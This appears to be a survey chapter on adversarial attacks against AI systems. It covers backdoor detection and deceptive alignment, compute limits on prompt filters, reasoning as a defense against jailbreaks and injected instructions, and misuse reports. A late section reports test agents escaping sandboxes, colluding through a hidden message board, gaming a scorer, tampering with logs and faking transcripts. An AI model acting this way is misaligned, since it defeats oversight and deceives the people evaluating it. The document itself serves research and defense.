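Defense is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on one input and toss a coin to decide which one to call the original, leaving the defender no way to tell which it was.

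With unlimited computation, the defender's best probability of error is of order d·ε or 1/2, whichever is smaller, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function it received and trains a new rule on them. It then checks whether this rule agrees with the function on the suspicious input. About 80% of such samples contain no input affected by the backdoor, so the new rule usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

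With d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the defender errs with probability at most about 0.015%. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because a function from a simple class must be unusual to make such a rare exception. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

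This defense generally takes exponential time. Efficient defense is possible for every class that has an efficient learning algorithm, because the defender can use that algorithm to train the new rules. It is also possible for some classes that can't be learned efficiently, although the known examples are artificial.

A defender can detect backdoors in decision trees without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf at depth k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches a depth of 30 or more. Suppose the backdoor affects at most one input in 10¹⁸, or about 2⁻⁶⁰. The depths that the trigger reaches in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 60. Since the trigger is random, its leaf in the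 original tree is almost certainly shallower than 30, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any that reaches a depth of 30 or more.

If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient backdoor defense works for all polynomial-size programs. An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. The attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, changes its output on the trigger and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can then do at most negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win, because programs that fit in a million bits have VC dimension at most a million, and this backdoor affects only one of 2ⁿ inputs.

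Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when it doesn't. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nothing would choose the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, and the voting defense may depend on a random trigger. That defense also requires training new rules, which is unsatisfying if a similar training process caused the problem. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a model computes its answer, as the depth check does for trees.

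A trained network may also be hard to interpret even if no one obfuscated it. But unlike the defender in the game, its developers have access to the training data and the whole training process. In the obfuscated construction, the original function's secret key would be enough to expose the trigger.

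## When attacker and defender have unequal computation

Defining a feasible attack as one that runs in polynomial time works well when a secret key makes every attack take longer than anyone could wait. The definition is too coarse for a chatbot, whose operator and attackers rent the same processors by the hour. Running times of n² and n⁴ are both polynomial, but for n = 1,000 the first is a million steps and the second is a trillion. A theorem about all polynomial-time attackers doesn't distinguish an attacker with ten times the defender's computation from one with a thousandth of it, so it can't show how large an advantage either side needs.

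In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study the ratio between the attacker's and defender's resources. They measure each side's resources by the size of the circuit that performs its computation, which is roughly its running time. Their attacker can submit any input, whereas Garg and colleagues' definition of computational robustness covers only small changes to an honest input.

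### What it takes to fool a defender

The game starts with a random draw of a distribution μ of ordinary inputs and a rule for which answers are correct. Neither side knows the outcome, but both can collect as many labeled examples as their size allows. The defender answers each input and can also flag it as suspicious.

An attack fools a defender if it meets two conditions:

- The defender's answers are wrong with at least some fixed probability.
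- The defender flags the attacker's inputs about as often as ordinary ones.

An attacker can easily meet either condition alone. It can send strange inputs that no small circuit answers correctly, but the defender will notice them. It can also avoid detection by forwarding ordinary inputs, but these do no harm.

A transferable attack is one procedure that fools every defender up to a given size. The attacker sends its input without seeing any defender's model, and each defender can study the input before answering. In an adversarial defense, the defender goes first, publishing a model and a rule for flagging inputs and keeping only some random bits secret. The attacker studies the model and the rule before sending its input. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and no attacker up to a given size may fool it.

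A task could in principle have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defense. If no transferable attack exists, every attack fails against some defender, but different attacks may fail against different defenders, and an adversarial defense must be a single defender that withstands every attack.

Under the definition, a defense only has to flag attacks at a different rate from ordinary inputs. It doesn't have to identify which inputs are malicious, and there is no limit on how often it can flag honest inputs.

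### One attack or one defense

Suppose circuits of size a little below √S can learn a classification task. Gluch and colleagues prove that at least one of the following exists, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

- an attack of size S that fools every defender smaller than √S
- a defense of size S that withstands every attacker smaller than √S

With S = 10¹², for example, the weaker side has a size of about a million.

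The proof treats the contest as a game between attackers and defenders of size about √S. The game's table has a row for every such attacker and a column for every such defender. Each entry is the sum of the defender's probability of answering correctly and its advantage in flagging the attack, which the attacker tries to minimize and the defender to maximize. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value that each side can guarantee by choosing its circuit at random. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a side can get close to this value by choosing at random among relatively few circuits, here about √S. A single circuit that contains all of these has size about S, which explains the quadratic gap.

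If the value is low, the attacker's random mixture of circuits is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender has a good mixture. The defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and uses the mixture to check it. To do this, the defender tosses a secret coin. On heads, it flags an input if the mixture would. On tails, it flags an input if the mixture and the classifier give different labels. An attack that makes the classifier err where the mixture is right makes their labels differ, which raises the flag rate.

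The theorem's constants are weak. If the learner's error is 1%, the theorem guarantees that either an attack or a defense exists. The attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time, with flag rates within one percentage point of normal. The defense ensures that every small attacker either causes errors less than 25% of the time or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all ordinary inputs, an operator would need hundreds of millions of inputs to notice this change. Earlier work by Gluch and others had allowed a third possibility, a watermark that proves who trained a model. Gluch and colleagues show that the earlier result also implies a choice between attack and defense, but for an attack that causes 10% errors, the flag rates could differ from normal by as much as 80 percentage points.

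Some tasks have a defense, and others have a transferable attack. Thresholds have a defense that works even against attackers of unlimited size, because the defender can flag any input in the gap where the threshold could still lie. If the learned threshold has an error of at most 1% with 99% probability, an attacker that causes errors 5% of the time must raise the flag rate by at least two percentage points. A transferable attack exists, for example, when each ordinary input contains its label twice, once in plain text and once encrypted, and the encrypted copy determines the correct answer. A learner can read the plain copy, but if an attacker chooses the two copies independently, every feasible defender is wrong about half the time and can't tell that anything is unusual. A similar addition to any classification task creates a transferable attack without changing the labels of its ordinary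 inputs.

Gluch and colleagues regard the result as good news either way, since a defender either has a defense or knows that no other design of the same size would help. In practice, the defender wouldn't know which case applies, because the proof shows that suitable circuits exist but gives no feasible way to find them. The quadratic gap is also very large. A defense of size 10²⁴ would only have to withstand attackers of size about 10¹², and a modern graphics processor performs that many operations in about a millisecond.

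### Computing after the input arrives

The coin-toss defense fails in generative tasks, such as writing a program, because two different answers to the same input can both be correct. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defense when the gap is slightly less than quadratic.

The task has an active defense, in which the defender publishes a model but can compute further after the input arrives. If training has size S, the active defender uses about √S computation per input, times a polynomial factor, and withstands attackers of size up to order S. No published model from training of size S can withstand such attackers on its own. Attackers of size about √S times the computation needed to run the model once can defeat every such model.

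The task is based on a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't speed it up. An input contains the state after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer must carry the calculation at least √ℓ steps further. Training of size S can reach only about step S, so any published model fails somewhere near that step. An attacker can find where it fails by giving the model's answers back to it as new inputs. With S = 10¹², this takes around two million rounds. Encryption hides how far along an input is, so the model can't identify the inputs that are too hard for it.

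An active defender continues the calculation from the state it receives, so it doesn't need to prepare for every question. The attacker can't have gone much beyond step S, so about √S more steps are enough. A second task uses training examples in place of steps. A defender who trained on a million examples needs about 4,000 fresh ones to answer an input that would defeat any published model also trained on a million.

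These proofs need strong cryptographic assumptions. The first task requires calculations that parallel hardware can't speed up, proofs that anyone can extend one step at a time, and encryption that lets people compute on data without decrypting it. The second task replaces these calculations with digital signatures and needs short proofs that reveal nothing about the signatures.

Active defenses have no comparable advantage for classification. A defender can use one to check a published classifier, as in the coin-toss construction, and the result is an ordinary adversarial defense about as large as training and inference combined. It is unknown whether classification needs a quadratic gap, or whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defense once the gap is large enough.

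The theorem supports the idea that computation at prediction time can improve robustness, but its active defender never uses the published model. It performs a separate calculation that comes with a proof, which is quite different from running a language model for longer. Evidence from image classifiers is also discouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others in which no defense that computed at prediction time improved on static ones once attackers adapted to it, although all of them increased the computation needed for predictions.

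### Prompt filters that run faster than the model

Many operators put a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts. The filter runs on every prompt, so it usually has to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computation can make reliable filtering impossible.

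They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. The adversarial source takes about as much computation to run as the innocent one, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompts apart. The filter's designer can query the model while training the filter but can't inspect the model's weights. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of calculations.

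If the model cooperates with malicious users, for instance by sharing a secret key with them, even a filter that is slower than the model can fail. This holds for filters with any polynomial running time, and the proof in this case assumes only that one-way functions exist.

Checking the model's output instead of the prompt doesn't always help either. Ball and colleagues prove that for every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are all harmful by a particular standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm directly. The result matters when harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan with subtle discriminatory effects, but not when a filter can easily recognize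 harmful text.

All these theorems concern models constructed for the proofs, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses should still worry people, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed artificial until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. Their conclusion that external filters can't make AI systems safe goes further than the theorem, which rules out a general method that produces a reliable fast filter for every possible model. A fast filter could still work well for a particular trained model. An operator would have to test for this, and the tests would cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

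### Longer reasoning as a defense

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can spend more computation on an input after it arrives. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this extra computation makes the models harder to attack. They varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the malicious text or the number of attempts. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

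Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or the correct answer plus one. For a fixed amount of attacker resources, the attack's success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. Some attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, perhaps because the model needed a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

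Another test applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests. The score for each request was the average quality of the worst 10% of responses. This is the conditional value at risk for an attacker with σ = 0.1, where the base distribution is a random choice of jailbreak. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning, but the test included no new jailbreaks.

Reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that rewrote forbidden requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to their grading, because the requested information could be legitimate in its new context. But real safety policies have the same problem, and more reasoning doesn't settle what a policy should allow.

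Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried them at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

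If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an average over 20 prompts would have a standard error of about 22%. The difference between the lowest and highest levels would then be about two standard errors, and the three levels in between would be indistinguishable. Even if the averages are exact, attackers needed only about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The levels describe the effort requested, not the operations used, so the table doesn't show how much more computation the defender needed for the improvement.

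An attacker may also be able to reduce the defender's computation. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that caused o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more effective. The prompt worked much less well on o1-preview. An operator can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when forced to reason longer. But if the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One simple explanation is that every extra word is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each word independently had a 0.01% chance of doing so, the risk would be about 10% over 1,000 words and 63% over 10,000.

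Longer reasoning also did little against manipulated images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Zaremba and colleagues in which images altered to mislead other models fooled a version of o1 46% of the time. The highest level of reasoning shown reduced this only to 39%. The paper suggests that extra computation helps only if training has already prepared the model for inputs similar to the attack. Otherwise, the model can't follow its safety instructions on the altered input, however long it thinks.

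They tested this on three related vision-language models, one with no training on attacked images, one with light training and one with heavy training. The attacker knew the model's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 64 of the usual 255 brightness levels. The defender used extra computation crudely, by repeating a security instruction in the prompt up to five times. Attacks on the heavily trained model took an average of 25 optimization steps without the instruction and 63 when it appeared five times. For the model with no such training, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. When the limit on pixel changes was 16 levels, the lightly trained model also benefited, and the number of steps rose from 19 to 27.

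Asking the models to reason before classifying 200 altered images gave less clear results. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model with no training on attacks, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the two larger gains as statistically significant, but gains of 13, 19 and 22 images aren't very different. Two much larger models without this training gained 0.5 and 5 points. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model improved significantly with longer reasoning only after light training of its image encoder. Most of the models were small, and training on attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

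### The price of an attack

Studies of jailbreaks usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, although one attempt can take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the floating-point operations an attack uses. They tested ten open models of up to eight billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and got similar results on 100 from another. An attack had up to ten steps per request, and another language model judged whether it had succeeded.

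The table compares three attacks. GCG uses the target's weights to optimize a piece of text, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and the third, which needs the least computation, inserts the request into ready-made templates. The entries give the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at the point where an attack had succeeded on half of the requests. A dash means the attack never succeeded on half.

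| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 52 |
| after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| after reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

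Later training didn't always increase the computation needed for an attack. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning, and the next two stages made it easier. With extra safety training, Qwen3 took somewhat more computation to attack with PAIR and templates but became much more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language attacks, while GCG produces text unlike anything in that training. With templates, the computation needed to attack the safety-trained model varied about fivefold across types of harm, from cybercrime (lowest) to harassment (highest).

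GCG used 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. Much of this increase comes from the target's size rather than better resistance, because most of GCG's computation goes to running the target model, and a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run. The defender's computation rises by the same factor, so the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's rises by a factor of only about 1.4. The computation for templates rose only 2.8-fold, but that figure includes the judge, which uses the same amount for every target.

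An ordinary 250-word answer from the 7B model takes about 3.5 trillion operations by the paper's formula, if each word is one token. Reaching half of the requests with templates therefore takes an attacker about as much computation as seven ordinary answers, and GCG takes about as much as 114. These ratios are far from the quadratic gap in the classification theorem. A defense of size 10²⁴ is guaranteed to withstand attackers of about one trillion operations, even if each operation counts as only one gate, and the attack in the table with the fewest operations used eight times that many.

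An attacker can also use less computation by preparing an attack on a small model and using it on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized text on the 0.5B model and tried it on an 8B Qwen3 model, where it succeeded on 15% of the requests. Additional computation hardly raised this figure. Such an attack is much weaker than a transferable attack in the theorem's sense, which must fool every defender up to a given size and escape detection.

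Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, as in conventional computer security. The measured costs are still very low. GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. At a rental price of $1 per hour, that is at most five cents per request. The true costs could be even lower, because none of the attacks adapted to a particular defense. Larger commercial models might cost more to attack, but the study didn't test any. The automated judge can also make mistakes, and it counted every harmful answer equally, whether or not it was useful to an attacker.

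## What attackers on deployed AI systems do

The models in the earlier sections depend on facts about attackers that can't be proved mathematically. The bound for a smooth attacker depends on how concentrated the attacker's inputs are, and several results hold only if the attacker doesn't adapt. Other bounds depend on the share of traffic that attackers control, and computational limits help only if attackers' access and effort are limited in practice. Security researchers, surveys and AI companies' misuse reports provide evidence on all four, but few of their numbers can be used directly in the formulas.

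### Guessing instead of calculating

Most published attacks on classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry objected that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from a gradient-based attack.

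They also studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fake websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

These attacks required little mathematics, but they still cast doubt on smoothness. An attacker's inputs can be concentrated relative to μ even if no input repeats. If all of its pages fall in a region that contains only one in a million ordinary pages, σ is at most 10⁻⁶. Nobody estimated that probability for the phishing pages, so their σ is unknown.

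The sample also leaves out the attacks that would matter most, because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient-based attack could make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove what real attackers do.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to systems that companies had deployed to millions of users. They also concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than most of those in research papers, and just as hard to stop. They found that even attackers who knew every component and parameter of a system seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, which would deprive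 an adaptive attacker of feedback. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that adversarial attacks to hide objects from military AI require a lot of knowledge, and that older methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If the detector failed on one in a million ordinary draws, 320 such draws would have had about a 0.03% chance of producing even one success. Either the detector was much less reliable than that or the contestants' pages were far from ordinary draws. A small number of queries therefore doesn't imply that an attacker is close to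 smooth.

### What outsiders can query

Many attacks in the research literature assume access that outsiders don't have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could both query and inspect, while 34.6% described systems that would allow attacks that need queries but no view of the model's internals.

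The next table compares the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published attacks of the second type need. About 19% of the practitioners didn't answer the question about how many queries they allow.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
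| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

An attack that needs 500 queries would thus be possible on between 24% and 29% of these systems. Most practitioners allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, but researchers have concentrated on the range in between.

The survey also indicates how much training data an attacker could corrupt. Of 16 papers on data poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, 30% took none, and another 20% took less than 10%. These figures give only an upper bound on η, because an attacker who could alter public data may not do so.

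The practitioners reported what they believed about their own systems, so their answers omit any access they didn't know about. The survey ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT.

Network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic and alert staff to possible attacks, are an extreme case of limited access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders never see the alerts and so can't use them to improve an attack. Attackers also can't change traffic freely, because a packet with a false length or flag may never be processed at its destination. In a March 2026 version of the paper, they review attacks published since 2022 and find three routes that might be practical: random changes, indirect feedback, and training a substitute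 model on similar data. In their experiments, regularly retraining the detector made gradient-based attacks less effective, even though the new training data contained no examples of attacks.

An attacker without feedback has to choose its inputs in advance, like an oblivious adversary. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacker may still find out whether the intrusion as a whole succeeded.

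The same two researchers tested about 2,200 detector configurations in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Small networks with few input features resisted attacks better than deep networks, even deep networks trained on attacks. With the largest input changes tested, attacks fooled the best small network less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deep networks trained on attacks. But the attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, an assumption the paper calls intentionally generous. The paper reports no new observations of real attackers and cites Apruzzese and colleagues on how they behave. It also attributes part of the small networks' success to hidden gradients, which would hinder only an attacker who computes gradients.

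### Misuse that AI companies detect

Anyone with an account can query a chatbot, so the limits on access are much weaker. The attackers' goals also differ. A phisher wants the detector to misclassify a page, whereas someone who misuses a chatbot usually wants its help, and the system fails if it complies.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users were now distinguished by orchestration, or how well they organized AI to carry out an operation with many steps, and no longer by technical skill.

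OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, or about two a month. Most of the activity in its reports added AI to methods that criminals and propagandists already used. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organized crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its scams more efficient and less prone to errors. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes attackers using AI alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts.

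Both companies' reports contain evidence that attackers adapt:

- A covert influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after OpenAI had acted against it.
- Some users removed well-known signs of AI writing from their text, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).
- Some operations used different companies' models for different stages of their work, which OpenAI noted again in February 2026.
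- Criminals "continually attempt to find ways around" safeguards, in the words of a report by Anthropic (2025).

Adaptation is harder to observe when attackers switch between different companies' models. If one company's model refuses a request and another's accepts it, the first company sees only the failed attempt.

The effort behind these operations varies widely. OpenAI's cases from June 2025 include comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. At the other extreme, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on other covert operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the whole effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

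Editing a status report is an everyday request, and only the purpose made this one harmful. An attacker who sends such requests might hardly differ from ordinary users, so the attacker's σ could be fairly large. But the models assume that the input alone determines whether helping is a failure. That assumption doesn't hold for these requests, and even a company with complete logs couldn't count such attacks reliably.

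Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the main trend in cyberattacks as lower costs rather than new kinds of attack. This is consistent with the low computing costs researchers have measured in the laboratory. All but one of the cases involved models below Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. Attackers may have had less access to those models, less success with them, or more success avoiding detection when they used them.

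None of these figures gives the attackers' share of traffic. The figure of 832 accounts is reported without the total number of accounts, and the number of disrupted networks doesn't show how many queries each one sent. The share also depends on where in the system it is measured. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks. Few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom, so attacks can make up a very different share of its inputs than of the site's traffic.

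### Copying an attack that works

If one person finds a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and publishes it, thousands of others can submit it unchanged. They need neither skill nor computation, and they don't have to adapt until the prompt stops working. If the prompt had a probability of 10⁻⁹ under ordinary traffic and comes to make up 10% of all attack attempts, then σ for attackers as a group is at most 10⁻⁸.

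People share attack prompts in online communities. *PrompTrend* (2025) draws on these communities to find weaknesses in language models, because formal security tests can miss what circulates there. But a collection of shared prompts doesn't show how often people use each one. There seem to be no public figures on this, so it isn't clear what share of attacks use copied prompts.

A prompt can work beyond the setting it was written for. In the experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, some prompts that defeated o1-preview at one level of reasoning also worked at other levels. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested templates that an attacker can reuse for any request. Even a copied prompt that usually fails can be worth trying, since another attempt costs almost nothing.

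*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists an email that makes an AI assistant steal data and forward the same email to the user's contacts. If it spread, almost all the attack traffic would be copies of one text, but it has been demonstrated only in a laboratory, and nobody has observed it in real use. The same list includes a severe vulnerability that Microsoft fixed before it knew of any attacks, so a serious flaw isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

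### AI agents as attackers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

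About 1,200 agents were taking a test called ExploitGym in separate sandboxes that should have isolated them from one another, but they found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

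noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's account of the report, says that 700 agents joined the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. It also says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been faked by the agents. Most of the attacking agents wanted information about how the scorer worked, not the answers to the test, according to Platformer. The scorer never checked the transcripts, so much of this effort was pointless. A few agents briefly considered alerting a person, but none did.

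The incident provides unusually direct evidence on three of the four facts. The agents adapted for days, shared a single cheat, and had far more time and better tools than a typical person with a chatbot account. Their share of Hugging Face's traffic is unknown, but about 58% of the agents in the test took part.

That percentage is a problem for any model that limits attackers to a small share of participants. Suppose tests of isolated agents showed that each had a 5% chance of misbehaving. If 1,200 agents acted independently, about 60 would misbehave, and the number would almost never exceed 100. But agents that can communicate and run on the same or similar models aren't independent. One discovery can change the behavior of hundreds of them at once, which is much less likely among unrelated customers.

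Other developers had incidents during tests in the same months. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) covers an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It cites Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents and Google's statement that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. According to The Decoder, METR counted 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or inventing results.

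In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK institute also examined whether an OpenAI model makes unauthorized attacks on targets through their software suppliers. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the honest user who gave it the task would unintentionally become a source of attacks.

### Attackers that the reports miss

An AI company can report only the misuse it detects. Suppose 1,000 careless operations and 1,000 careful ones misuse a chatbot, and the company catches half of the careless ones but only 1% of the careful ones. Its records would contain 500 careless operations and ten careful ones, so attackers would appear less skilled and adaptive than they are.

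Companies then choose which cases to publish, which can bias the picture in the opposite direction. The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly. CyberScoop quotes a warning in Anthropic's September 2026 report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A reader of such reports would overestimate how inventive the average detected attacker is, but might still underestimate attackers who escape detection. People who run open models on their own computers may not appear in any company's records.

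Information about AI agents has different gaps. The best-documented incidents happened during tests, where developers keep detailed logs and look for misbehavior. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could redact parts of METR's report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where it notes an omission. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also discusses information that OpenAI had not disclosed.

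Testers who try to break a system provide cleaner numbers, such as the 11 to 23 attempts per success in the experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, but their incentives differ from those of criminals. The testers' task was to break the model's rules, so they had reason to continue, whereas a criminal may give up, switch to another model or do the work without AI. A criminal may also have much more time and a much larger reward. A test's scoring also changes behavior. In the phishing competition, the winning team used the fewest queries but submitted last, while the third-place team submitted first. A criminal whose phishing pages will soon be taken down might prefer the faster method.

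The table summarizes the evidence for each type of attacker. "Unknown" means the available reports don't give enough information for even a rough estimate.

| Attacker | Concentration | Adaptation | Share of traffic | Access and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishers facing a detector | Mostly unlike the training data; σ unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Usually no view of the model; old techniques often suffice |
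| Outsiders facing an intrusion detector | Unknown | Difficult without feedback | Unknown | No direct queries; effort unknown |
| Criminals using chatbots | Unknown | Yes, they look for ways around safeguards | Unknown | Ordinary accounts; effort varies widely |
| State-linked operators using chatbots | Some requests look ordinary; σ unknown | Yes, some use several models | Unknown | Sustained, with large resources |
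| People who copy shared prompts | Very high | Little need until the prompt fails | Unknown | Ordinary accounts; almost no effort |
| Human testers | Unknown, though some prompts work in several settings | Yes | Not applicable | 11 to 23 attempts per success in one experiment |
| AI agents in the Hugging Face incident | High for the shared cheat; otherwise unknown | Yes, over several days | Unknown; about 58% of the agents took part | Powerful tools and days of coordinated work |

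## Whether a middle model supports a guarantee for AI systems

Testing a system on ordinary inputs gives an average-case guarantee: the system rarely fails on inputs like those in the test. An operator who wants to claim that it also rarely fails under attack can assume a limit on the attacker and apply one of the theorems for that limit. The argument then has four premises:

1. Attackers obey the limit that the theorem assumes.
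2. The operator can bound the size of the limit, such as σ or an attacker's budget, before the attack.
3. The theorem covers the harm at issue.
4. The limit still holds once attackers know the defense and have better tools.

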